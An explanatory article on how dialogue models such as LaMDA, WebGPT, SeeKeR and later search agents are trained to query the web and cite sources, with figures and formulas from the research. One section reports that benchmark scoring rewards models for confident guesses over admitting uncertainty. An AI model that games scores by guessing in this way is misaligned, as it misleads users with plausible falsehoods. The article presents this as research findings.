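# Training dialogue models to search the web and cite sources: LaMDA, WebGPT and their successors

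## Why language models state falsehoods and what a search engine adds

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use those probabilities to write replies one word or piece of a word at a time. The replies are fluent on almost any subject, whether or not they are true. From 2021, laboratories including OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind tried to reduce the falsehoods by training models to use a web search engine. The model writes a query, receives text from web pages and composes an answer, usually with citations. In the early systems, paid workers supplied much of the training material by doing the task themselves or judging the models' output.

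### How a model acquires facts

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over the whole collection, this amounts to minimising the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. The model can then generate text by sampling a token, appending it, and sampling again. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model with up to 137 billion parameters, which took about 58 days to pre-train on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text.

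Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples to give the model a particular behaviour. To improve LaMDA's conversation, for instance, Google collected 6,400 dialogues between the model and crowdworkers, who are paid to write, correct or rate training text. Fine-tuning is less dependable for adding facts. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on new information could lower the rate of false statements at first and raise it later.

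Training does not store facts as records that someone could look up or correct. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because its training text made that continuation probable. Country capitals appear often in that text, but a private person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. The parameters also stay fixed once training ends. A model trained on text from 2020 may well name the winner of that year's French Open tennis tournament, but it has no information about the 2021 winner and will still assign probabilities to names if someone asks.

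### Two kinds of falsehood

A hallucination is a statement by a model that looks plausible but is false or has no basis in any source. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces the problem to programs older than chatbots, which turned data tables into prose, translated between languages or summarised documents, and produced fluent sentences with no basis in their input. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, all wrong.

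Language models state falsehoods for different reasons. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for one kind, imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are probable given the training text. Its 817 questions are ones that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest version gave a true answer about glass and reflected light. The larger model had learned its training text better, including the superstition.

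Lin and colleagues found the same pattern across families of models. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. On control questions with the same syntax but no misconception behind them, larger models did better. This favours imitation as the explanation over an artefact of question selection, which was a possibility because Lin and colleagues built 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right.

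Non-imitative falsehoods arise when the model has not learned its training text well enough. For example, GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) puts most hallucinations in this category. The invented birthdays also belong there. Kalai and his co-authors use "hallucination" more broadly, for any plausible falsehood, including copied misconceptions.

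A web search may supply a fact that the model lacks. Superstitions also appear on the web, often many times over, so searching helps against them only if the model finds reliable pages and uses them over the others.

### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and his co-authors tried to explain both why pre-training produces hallucinations and why later training fails to remove them. On pre-training, their argument compares writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier if one labels a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Now test this classifier on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. The authors prove that

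err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training distribution at that threshold. Pre-training tends to make δ small. For birthdays the term |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. What remains is the classifier's error rate, and no classifier can tell right dates from wrong ones when the training data contain no pattern that separates them.

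In a simplified version of this setting, the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in its training text was true. The result applies to models that have had no training beyond pre-training, and it does not make hallucination inevitable. The paper gives the example of a program that uses a fixed table of answers and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates.

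Later training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" at the right moments. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers select and tune models by their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit.

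OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, with almost three times as many false answers.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1−t) points for each error. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The deduction is three points at t = 0.75 and nine at t = 0.9.

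Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the idea on four models from late 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They added a simple safeguard in which each model answered every question twice and withheld its answer if it judged the two replies inconsistent. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the safeguard reduced the errors of Google's Gemini 3 Pro but also lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%. With one point deducted per error, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52. The results for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 changed in the same directions.

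That experiment shows which behaviour a scoring rule favours, but not that developers have turned down such safeguards because of leaderboards. The explanation for why hallucinations persist depends on their having done so. Not all tests penalise a model for declining to answer. TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave that answer would get a perfect score for truthfulness, and the test's designers had to score informativeness separately. Kalai and his co-authors reply that such tests carry little weight on the leaderboards that matter.

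Web access leaves the incentive to guess in place. If a search turns up nothing conclusive, a guess still outscores "I don't know", and the answers to some questions, such as an unlisted birthday, cannot be found online. Searching also does not fix mistakes like miscounting the letters in a word. The grading rule therefore matters for search systems too, especially those that developers train by rewarding correct final answers.

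### Two ways to bring in outside text

Even so, a model that can read a relevant page doesn't have to rely only on its parameters. Shuster and colleagues reported in 2021 that retrieved text reduced hallucination in conversation. Developers have supplied such text in two main ways.

One is to train a retriever, a component that picks passages from a fixed collection. The retriever turns the query and every passage into a list of numbers, an embedding, and ranks the passages by

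p(passage | query) ∝ exp(embed(passage) · embed(query)).

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the embeddings point the same way. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities. If a collection held only three passages, with dot products of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. The model then writes its answer with the highest-scoring passages in its input.

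Three systems of 2020 use this formula and differ in how the retriever learns. Dense passage retrieval (DPR) needs a dataset that marks the relevant passages for each question, and training pushes their scores up relative to those of other passages. Retrieval-augmented language modelling (REALM) and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) need no such labels. They train the retriever and the answering model together, on the probability of the right text:

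p(answer | query) = Σ p(passage | query) · p(answer | query, passage),

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. If a passage makes the right answer more probable, training raises that passage's score. This works because every term is differentiable: the training procedure can calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the result, and follow that gradient.

The other way is to let the model use an existing search engine, as a person would. The model writes a query as ordinary text, the engine returns results, and the model continues from there. Thoppilan and colleagues draw the same distinction between most earlier retrieval work, in which the models themselves indexed and ranked the sources, and LaMDA, which learned to use an outside tool. Gradients don't pass through a commercial search engine's ranking, so the model has to learn to search in other ways, such as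 by imitating people who search well or by trial and error against a score.

Nakano and colleagues, who chose Microsoft's Bing for WebGPT, accepted that drawback for two reasons. Search engines were already very good and covered a great many up-to-date documents, which a collection frozen at training time cannot match. People also use search engines well, so a model can learn to search by imitating them. Nakano and colleagues also considered this approach more transparent, because queries, visited pages and quoted extracts are all readable. Someone who doubts an answer can retrace how the model arrived at it, which is not possible when documents are retrieved by the dot product of two embeddings. A trained retriever still has the advantage of fast optimisation, and its developers control what is in the collection, which they cannot do with the open web.

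### True, supported and cited

An answer drawn from web pages can be right or wrong in more ways than an answer from memory. A claim is true if it matches the world. It is supported if a cited source or common knowledge backs it. It has a citation if the answer points to a source for it, whatever that source contains.

Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether a source supports it. A model that guesses a birthday will be right about once in 365 times, but even a correct guess isn't based on evidence. In one of the failures that Nakano and colleagues highlighted, WebGPT relied on an untrustworthy page and told a questioner that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Such a claim can be false even when the cited source supports it. WebGPT also made mistakes when it paraphrased or combined its sources, so it could cite a page for a sentence that the page did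 not support.

Google used separate metrics for whether sources support LaMDA's claims and whether LaMDA cites its sources. Both are percentages of the responses that make claims about the world. Groundedness is the percentage whose claims are supported by authoritative sources. Citation accuracy is the percentage that give the URLs of their sources, leaving out claims of well-known facts, such as "horses have four legs". Neither metric measures truth directly, and Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that grounding a response in known sources does not guarantee that it is accurate.

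The laboratories still had a practical reason to judge answers by whether their sources support them. Checking a technical or vague claim from scratch may take an expert. Checking whether a quoted passage supports it takes much less expertise, and evaluators agree more often. However, the truth of the answer then depends on the quality of the source. When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it also warned that citations give an answer an "air of authority" that can hide basic errors.

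### The systems, 2021 to 2026

- **July 2021, Internet-augmented dialogue (Facebook).** The model turns the conversation into a search query and writes its reply with the results in view.
- **December 2021, WebGPT (OpenAI).** A version of GPT-3 operates a text-only web browser and answers long questions with quoted references.
- **January 2022, LaMDA (Google).** A dialogue model drafts a reply, then checks and rewrites it with the help of a search system, a calculator and a translator.
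- **March 2022, GopherCite (DeepMind).** The model backs its answer with a verbatim quotation from a source.
- **September 2022, Sparrow (DeepMind).** A dialogue model decides when to search and shows its evidence, under a set of rules for its conduct.
- **2025 and 2026, search agents (many laboratories).** The model decides over several steps what to search for, what to read and when to answer, and much of its training rewards only a correct final answer.

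## How a conversation is turned into search queries

A search engine receives only the text of the query, so the model has to add any context the search needs from earlier in the conversation. Suppose a user has been chatting with a model about the first ascent of Mount Everest, by Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay, and asks, "How old was Hillary then?" Searching for those exact words may well bring up pages about Hillary Clinton. "Edmund Hillary age" identifies the person but not the event, and the top result could be an obituary that gives 88, his age when he died in 2008. A query such as "Edmund Hillary age first ascent of Everest 29 May 1953" should lead to the right answer, 33. The full date matters because Hillary turned 34 that July.

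Some follow-up questions contain a word that refers to an earlier turn, such as "it" in "When was it discovered?" Others leave the words out. *A Wrong Answer or a Wrong Question?* (Vakulenko, Longpre and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bare "When?" after the statement that Friedrich Miescher discovered DNA. CoQA is a collection of 127,000 questions from 8,000 conversations, and *CoQAR* (2022) cites its makers' estimate that 70% of the questions make proper sense only with the earlier turns.

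### Learning from people who search

In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) collected examples of people writing search queries during a chat by pairing crowdworkers for conversations in English. One, the "apprentice", picked an interest to talk about, such as a favourite tennis player. The other, the "wizard", had a search box beside the chat. At each turn the wizard could type a query, open the results, click on useful sentences and write a reply. They could also try another query or ignore the results.

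The Wizard of the Internet dataset contains 9,633 dialogues. Workers playing the wizard searched in 84.81% of their turns, typed 1.19 queries on average when they did, and used the results 80.3% of the time. They had to pass an automatic check on their use of search, so these figures don't show how often people need to search in ordinary conversation.

In a dialogue about Dylan Thomas, the apprentice named "Lament" as a favourite poem, and the wizard searched for "lament dylan thomas", adding the poet's name from earlier in the chat. Later, after they had discussed his early death, the wizard typed "poets who died young" and brought up Keats. Nobody had asked about other poets. In open conversation, then, a query can also steer where the talk goes next. (The wizard said that Keats died at 26. He was 25, so even a reply written after a search can teach a model something false.)

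Komeili and his co-authors trained two models on these records. The query generator learned to produce the wizard's query q from the conversation c by minimising −log p(q | c). The response model learned to produce the wizard's reply. Both started from BART-Large, a 400-million-parameter model with an encoder, which turns text into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes new text from them. The generator's training rewards it for matching human wording, regardless of what the query would find. When the researchers ran its queries, the top five results included, about 25% of the time, a page the wizard had used. This figure may understate how often the search succeeded, since another page may serve just as well.

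The response model takes in the first 256 tokens of each of five pages, using a method called Fusion-in-Decoder. The encoder processes each page separately, along with a copy of the conversation. The system then joins the five encodings end to end, and the decoder can draw on all of them as it writes each word. The model can therefore combine information from different pages, but it can also mix that information up. In one chat it credited Bruno Mars with work on the Cardi B song "Bodak Yellow", although he had only worked with her on other songs.

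Komeili and his co-authors also compared two sets of training pages for the response model. A model trained on pages found by human queries scored 20.0 for word overlap with the wizards' replies when tested with such pages, but only 14.1 when tested with pages found by generated queries. A model trained on pages found by generated queries scored 18.1 and 17.9 respectively. It therefore performed much better with imperfect search results, though it reproduced slightly less of the wizards' chosen sentences.

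For the human evaluation, crowdworkers held nearly 100 conversations with each of two BART-Large models and assessed about 750 replies per model. The models were trained on the same dialogues, but only one could search.

| Share of replies marked as | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Factually incorrect | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Consistent | 66.5% | 76.1% |
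| Engaging | 69.9% | 81.4% |

The difference in factual errors is about 14 replies, small enough that it could be due to chance. An error also counted only if the worker noticed it.

### One model for the query, the knowledge and the reply

The same laboratory tried to stop the mixing of facts by adding a step. Its system, SeeKeR (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022, *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*), runs a single model three times per reply. The model first writes a query, then copies the most relevant phrases or sentences from the top five pages, and finally writes the reply from the conversation and the copied text. Special markers in the input indicate which task to perform.

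Shuster and his colleagues trained SeeKeR's search step on the 42,306 queries in the training set of Wizard of the Internet. They had no queries written by people for a second version, which continues a piece of prose instead of chatting, so they trained its search step mainly to predict a web page's title from the page's opening.

Human judges marked 46.5% of SeeKeR's replies as knowledgeable, compared with 27.9% for BlenderBot 2, Facebook's previous chatbot with search, and 36.2% for BlenderBot 1, which had no search. Shuster and colleagues note that BlenderBot 2 can ignore the pages it finds and give a generic reply. The two systems with search had similar rates of factual errors, 3.9% for SeeKeR and 4.2% for BlenderBot 2, compared with 9.1% for BlenderBot 1. The extra step made replies more informative, but there is little evidence that it made them more accurate than BlenderBot 2's.

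*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor to SeeKeR with up to 175 billion parameters, which Meta put on a public website for adults in the United States. The model keeps SeeKeR's sequence of steps and adds a long-term memory of the user's remarks and a step before any query.

### Deciding whether to search

A message such as "My cat is black" probably doesn't require a search. BlenderBot 3 therefore first reads the latest turn and outputs either "do search" or "do not search". Shuster and colleagues derived the training labels from existing datasets. They labelled every question from three question-answering datasets "do search". For the Wizard dialogues, they based the label on whether the human had used looked-up knowledge in that turn. For datasets of small talk, they labelled a turn "do search" if the context contained an entity, such as a named person or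 place.

These labels only approximate whether a search would improve the reply. The entity rule could make the model search for "my friend Anna", and the question-answering data teach it to search even for facts it already gives reliably. In LaMDA, WebGPT and Sparrow, the model can write a query instead of a reply, so no separate module decides whether to search.

More recent models often search too much. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining unanswerable ones. Over-searching was more pronounced in reasoning models and in "deep research" systems, which gather material at length before they write. It got worse when results were irrelevant, and it built up over the turns of a conversation. Models declined more often when the results included negative evidence.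 An unnecessary search takes time, and the irrelevant text it brings in can contribute to a false answer.

### Rewriting the question

Another approach leaves the answering system unchanged and trains a separate model to rewrite each follow-up as a question that makes sense by itself. "When?" becomes "When was DNA discovered?", which any existing search system can handle. The first training data came from human rewrites, including about 40,500 in the CANARD dataset. *Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational via Question Rewriting* (Anantha, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2020) added QReCC, with 80,000 questions in nearly 14,000 conversations. Thirty professional annotators wrote follow-up questions, rewrote them, and entered the rewrites into a web search engine to find the answers, so they could see whether a rewrite worked.

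The annotators replaced words, most often pronouns, in 52% of the questions and only added words in 38%. For example, they changed "What are some of the main types?" to "What are some of the main types of Yoga?" Only 9% of the questions needed no change.

Anantha and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to produce such rewrites and searched 54 million passages with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Pronouns such as "it" are so common that they add almost nothing to a passage's score.

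| Question used | Relevant passage in top 10 | Relevant passage in top 100 | Word overlap with correct answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1% | 11.7% | 9.1 |
| Model's rewrite | 26.5% | 41.5% | 19.1 |
| Human rewrite | 32.8% | 49.4% | 21.8 |

Rewriting the questions more than doubled the answer score, and the model's rewrites came fairly close to the annotators'. But for half of the questions, even the annotators' rewrites did not bring a relevant passage into the top 100.

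A question that is clear to a person isn't always a good search query. The annotators' guidelines required them to stay as close to the original wording as possible. Vakulenko and her co-authors found a case in which the human rewrite "What are good sources of melatonin in food?" did not return a relevant passage as the top result, while a model's clumsier "What are good sources in food for melatonin" did.

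### Rewarding a query for what it finds

A query that reads well can still return poor search results, so developers can score each rewrite by the results it returns. *CONQRR* (2021), an early system, trained a rewriter by reinforcement learning but still relied on human rewrites. *ConvSearch-R1* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires no human rewrites, only the correct passage for each turn.

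It starts with a 3-billion-parameter model that writes rewrites after seeing a few examples. Those that bring the right passage to first place become fine-tuning data. In the second stage the model writes several rewrites for the same turn, the system runs each as a search, and the reward depends on the rank r of the right passage:

R(r) = 2 − (r − 1)/9 for ranks 1 to 10,

R(r) = (100 − r)/90 for ranks 11 to 100,

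and zero beyond that. Moving the passage from rank 80 to rank 20 raises the reward from 0.22 to 0.89. A reward for the top three places alone would be zero in both cases, so the model would learn nothing from the improvement.

Training then compares each rewrite with the others for that turn, using

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose three rewrites put the passage at ranks 1, 10 and 100, and receive rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The mean reward is 1, so training makes the first rewrite more probable and the last less probable. The middle rewrite's reward equals the mean, so it does not affect the update.

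Zhu and colleagues measured the result by mean reciprocal rank. A question scores 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the average is multiplied by 100. On QReCC the original questions scored 6.5, human rewrites 39.8, CONQRR 38.3 and the better version of ConvSearch-R1 56.5. Later papers test on about half of QReCC's original test questions, so these scores don't compare directly with the earlier ones. Although that version of ConvSearch-R1 scored higher than human rewrites, it brought the right passage into the top 100 less often, for 88.1% of questions against 98.5%.

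The trained rewriter sometimes added an invented passage resembling one that might contain the answer. This can help because the invented passage shares words with real ones, and its false details do no direct harm as long as the system uses it only as a query. However, a passage written before any search may use the wrong names or terms. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (Coelho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a rewriter that searches, reads the top five passages and rewrites again, up to five times. The reward uses the same scale and depends only on the last query.

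On TopiOCQA, whose conversations often change subject, the rewriter scored 41.4 for mean reciprocal rank, against 37.8 for the better version of ConvSearch-R1. On QReCC the score rose only from 56.5 to 57.2. The share of questions with the right passage in the top ten didn't rise on either dataset, so the improvement was in the order of the first few results. The rewriter does seem to use the passages it is given. When Coelho and colleagues replaced them with passages from an unrelated query, a similar score for the top three results on TopiOCQA fell from 40.6 to 25.3.

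The reward does not account for the computation that extra searches require. On TopiOCQA, 93% of runs reached a fifth rewrite, compared with 4% on QReCC. Both rewriters also learned from fixed collections in which every question had a known correct passage, and the open web has no such labels. Search agents use the loop of searching and reading for the whole task of answering a question.

### How a bad query spoils a correct reading

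A model can read a page accurately and still give the wrong answer. If the query about Hillary's age leaves out Everest and the search returns his obituary, the model could answer "88" and cite the obituary, which supports 88 as his age when he died, not when he climbed Everest.

Vakulenko and colleagues compared how much the wording of a question affects search and reading. They gave a passage-ranking system and a reading system each question in its original form, in a model's rewrite and in a human rewrite. For each system, they then looked at the questions that needed rewriting and that it got right with the human rewrite. Given the original wording of these questions, the ranking system put a relevant passage first for only 21%. The reading system, which received the right passage with every question, extracted the exact answer for 77%. Given a passage about Miescher, it may need little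 more than "When?" to pick out a date. A reading system that needs so little of the question may also extract an answer from the wrong page, so it is a poor safeguard against a bad query.

The QReCC results suggest that a question's wording also affects how well a model finds the answer within a page. When Anantha and colleagues supplied the right page, replacing the original questions with a model's rewrites still raised the answer score from 17.2 to 32.3. The model that read the pages had been trained only on human rewrites, which may explain part of the gap.

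In chat, a bad query can also make the model stray from the topic. Komeili et al. published a failed example involving a venue called Elsewhere. The model left the name out of its query, perhaps because "elsewhere" is also an ordinary word, and then didn't mention the venue in its reply.

Better queries would remove only some of the errors. When SeeKeR was tested on Wizard of the Internet with its own queries, its replies scored 8.3 for overlap with the sentences the wizards had relied on. The score rose to 12.7 when the model received the wizards' pages, and to 21.6 when it received the exact sentences. The measure favours the wizards' choices over other good sources, but the results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in picking the right sentences from the right page.

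## How LaMDA checks and rewrites its draft answers

LaMDA drafts a reply from its parameters alone, searches for evidence about the claims in the draft, and rewrites the draft before the user sees anything. Google trained it to do this on crowdworkers' corrections of its replies. Facebook's chatbots, by contrast, search first and then write a reply from the results.

Thoppilan and colleagues considered relying on a larger model instead, but even a large model goes out of date on facts such as the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age, and users may ask about anything. Crowdworkers talking to each other, too, made well-supported claims more often when they could look things up.

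### One input, three tools

LaMDA's toolset consists of a search system, a calculator and a translator. It takes a single string of text and returns a list of strings.

| Tool | Example input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 135+7721 | 7856 |
| Translator | hello in French | Bonjour |
| Search system | How old is Rafael Nadal? | Rafael Nadal / Age / 35 |

The toolset sends the string to all three tools, so the model doesn't have to pick one. It then joins the lists they return, with the calculator's results first, then the translator's, then the search system's. A tool that cannot parse the string returns an empty list, so the calculator adds nothing to the answer about Nadal.

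For some questions, such as Nadal's age, the search system returns a direct answer. It can also return snippets, which are short extracts from web pages, with each page's URL. Direct answers and calculator results have no URL, so the model has no source to cite for them. The model also has no command for opening a page, so it has to work from the snippets.

### What the crowdworkers corrected

Some crowdworkers chatted with LaMDA and corrected it as they went. Others read through records of earlier conversations, turn by turn. For each statement by the model, they answered up to three questions:

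1. Does it contain a claim that might need an outside source?
2. Is the claim about anything other than the persona that LaMDA has improvised?
3. Does it go beyond common sense?

If any answer was "no", the worker marked the statement "good" and moved on. For example, "I baked three cakes last week" needs no source because it describes an invented persona, but a claim about Julius Caesar's date of birth does. Thoppilan and colleagues treated a claim as common knowledge if three different workers all knew it to be true. This avoids many unnecessary searches, but it could let a popular misconception through, since three workers may well share it.

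If all three answers were "yes", the worker researched the claim with the toolset, using the same text-only interface that the model would use later, so workers could find evidence only in ways the model could copy. They could run as many queries as they wanted, then rewrite the statement so that its claims had good sources. If they used material from the open web, they added the URLs, either at the end of the message or as links on particular words.

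LaMDA's workers started from the model's drafts, whereas in Wizard of the Internet people wrote the replies themselves. LaMDA's training examples therefore contain the model's typical mistakes alongside the corrections.

Google collected about 40,000 annotated turns from 4,000 conversations in this way. In another 9,000 turns, workers labelled the model's own queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect. This is a small amount of data for a model of this size. Fine-tuning the largest LaMDA took 36 hours on 64 chips, about 0.2% of the chip time used for pre-training.

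### Two tasks and a loop

From the corrections, the model learned two tasks. The first is to write a query about the draft:

conversation + draft → "TS, query"

"TS" stands for toolset. The second task is to use what comes back:

conversation + draft + query + snippet → "User, corrected reply" or "TS, another query"

Suppose LaMDA drafts "He is 31 years old right now" about Rafael Nadal. It then writes "TS, Rafael Nadal's age" to query the toolset, which returns "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". The model can then write "User, He is 35 years old right now", or it can make another query first, such as "TS, Rafael Nadal's favorite song".

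The first word of the model's output determines where the rest goes. If it is "TS", the system sends the rest to the toolset, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. If it is "User", the system shows the rest to the user and ends the loop. Thoppilan and colleagues call the drafting step "Base" and the checking step "Research", but a single model performs both.

The model learned from the workers' examples when to stop searching, and no hand-written rule determines what it searches for or how often. It could in principle keep writing queries forever, so the developers limit the number when they run the system. In the paper's main example, the limit is four.

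### A false claim about Miró

In that example, one of the paper's authors asked LaMDA what it thought of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. The Base step drafted a friendly reply that praised her work, expressed a preference for the later pieces and said she was one of the artists who had inspired Joan Miró. The dates make this plausible-sounding claim unlikely, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

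The Research step then generated the query "Miró and Gascoigne". The toolset returned a snippet from the National Gallery of Australia's online catalogue that described how late in life Gascoigne had become an artist but did not mention Miró.

The model then repeated the query, which is how LaMDA moves down the list of results. The toolset returned the second-ranked snippet, which came from the same page. According to this snippet, Gascoigne had practised avant-garde ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement, before she turned to sculpture.

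The model's final reply to the user described her life course as inspiring, mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before sculpture, and ended with the URL of the gallery's page. It no longer included the claim about Miró, and the snippet supported the claim about flower arrangement that replaced it.

The model dropped the claim about Miró because it had found no evidence for it, though neither snippet contradicted it. It might also drop a true claim if the search missed the right page. The final reply also left out the opinion of the sculptures that the user had asked for.

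### Choosing among candidate replies

LaMDA writes several candidate replies at each turn and selects one using classifiers that predict how a person would rate each reply. The same model writes the replies and predicts the ratings, whereas most systems of this kind use a separate model as the classifier.

Crowdworkers judged whether replies were sensible, specific and interesting, and whether they broke any of Google's safety rules. Google turned each judgement into a line of training text containing the conversation, the reply, the name of the quality and a rating of 1 or 0. For example, the reply "Not much" to "What's up?" gets a 1 for sensible and a 0 for interesting. Google then trained the model to predict only the rating at the end of each line.

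To score a new candidate, the system adds the name of a quality after the reply and calculates the probability the model assigns to the desired rating. The model has already processed the conversation and the reply, so each score takes only a few more tokens.

The system first discards candidates whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

score = 3·P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

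and uses the highest. Suppose one candidate has probabilities of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.1, and a livelier one has 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The first scores 3.35 and the second 3.2, so the first wins. With equal weights the livelier reply would have won by 2.0 to 1.45. Thoppilan and colleagues chose the weight of three because it worked well for all their metrics.

None of the three terms measures truth directly. The instructions told raters to use their common sense and to mark factually wrong replies as not sensible, but did not ask them to do any research. A rater who knew little about art could have found the claim about Miró sensible, specific and interesting, so LaMDA also needs the Research step. For that step, the model also learned to predict the quality of its next action and whether it should call a tool or reply to the user.

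Google also used the classifiers to select training data. It ran them on 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept the 800,000 that they rated safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned the model to write replies like these.

All of this is supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce text or labels from a fixed set of examples. LaMDA's training has no reinforcement learning stage, in which the model would produce its own attempts and training would make the higher-scoring ones more probable. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, contrasts its method with LaMDA's on this point. It also notes that LaMDA's raters judged replies individually instead of choosing the better of two. The paper on Sparrow, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted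 human judgements* (2022), likewise names supervised fine-tuning as LaMDA's main training technique.

LaMDA learns to imitate the workers' poor queries along with the good ones and, unlike ConvSearch-R1, gets no reward based on what its queries find.

### Drafting first or searching first

Thoppilan and colleagues compare LaMDA, which drafts an answer before searching, with Komeili and colleagues' model, which receives search results before it writes. They chose to start with a draft so that they could train LaMDA to use evidence without losing the quality and safety it had gained from other fine-tuning. Their results are consistent with this. When they added search training to the largest model, the share of sensible replies fell from 92.8% to 92.3%, while specificity, interestingness and safety rose slightly. But they didn't test a version of LaMDA that searched first, so the figures don't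 show that it would have done worse.

A draft also gives the system specific claims to check. The user's question about Gascoigne didn't mention Miró, so a search based on the question alone would have had no reason to include him. A system that searched first would have had the gallery's page from the start and might never have mentioned Miró. But it could still have added a different unsupported claim, with no later step to catch it.

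*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) compared searching before and after answering on short factual questions. In "retrieve-then-read" systems, the search uses only the question, and a model then writes an answer from the passages found. In "post-hoc retrieval", a model answers from memory, and the system then searches with both the question and the answer for a supporting passage. Retrieve-then-read performed strongly but typically needed a lot of training data. Finding support for an existing answer remained difficult.

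That result doesn't transfer directly to LaMDA, because their post-hoc systems never changed the answer, whereas LaMDA can replace it. If a model answered wrongly from memory, those systems could at best find a passage containing the same error. Bohnet and colleagues group LaMDA with the retrieve-then-read systems, since it writes its final text with search results in its input.

In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) tested LaMDA's Research step more directly by giving it drafts to correct. They compared it with their own system, RARR, which also searches after the draft is written. RARR uses PaLM, another large Google model, and gives it a few worked examples in its input instead of fine-tuning it. The system writes questions about every aspect of the draft, finds evidence for each, and edits the draft only where a separate step detects that the evidence disagrees with it. Human judges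 assessed whether each revision completely preserved the draft's intent and what share of the revision's sentences the retrieved evidence fully supported.

| Drafts to correct | Intent preserved, LaMDA | Intent preserved, RARR | Supported sentences, LaMDA | Supported sentences, RARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | 26.0% | 90.0% | 18.3% → 30.4% | 35.4% → 43.4% |
| PaLM's step-by-step reasoning | 40.0% | 92.6% | 15.8% → 27.0% | 24.5% → 31.5% |
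| LaMDA's replies in conversation | 21.3% | 95.6% | 16.0% → 27.1% | 13.2% → 28.3% |

LaMDA's Research step increased support about as much as RARR did, or more, in the first two rows, and less in the third. But it usually changed what the text was about. For example, one draft correctly named the head of an Indian pay commission but gave the wrong year for its report. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and kept the rest. LaMDA replaced the whole passage with a remark about the commission's recommendations on the minimum salary.

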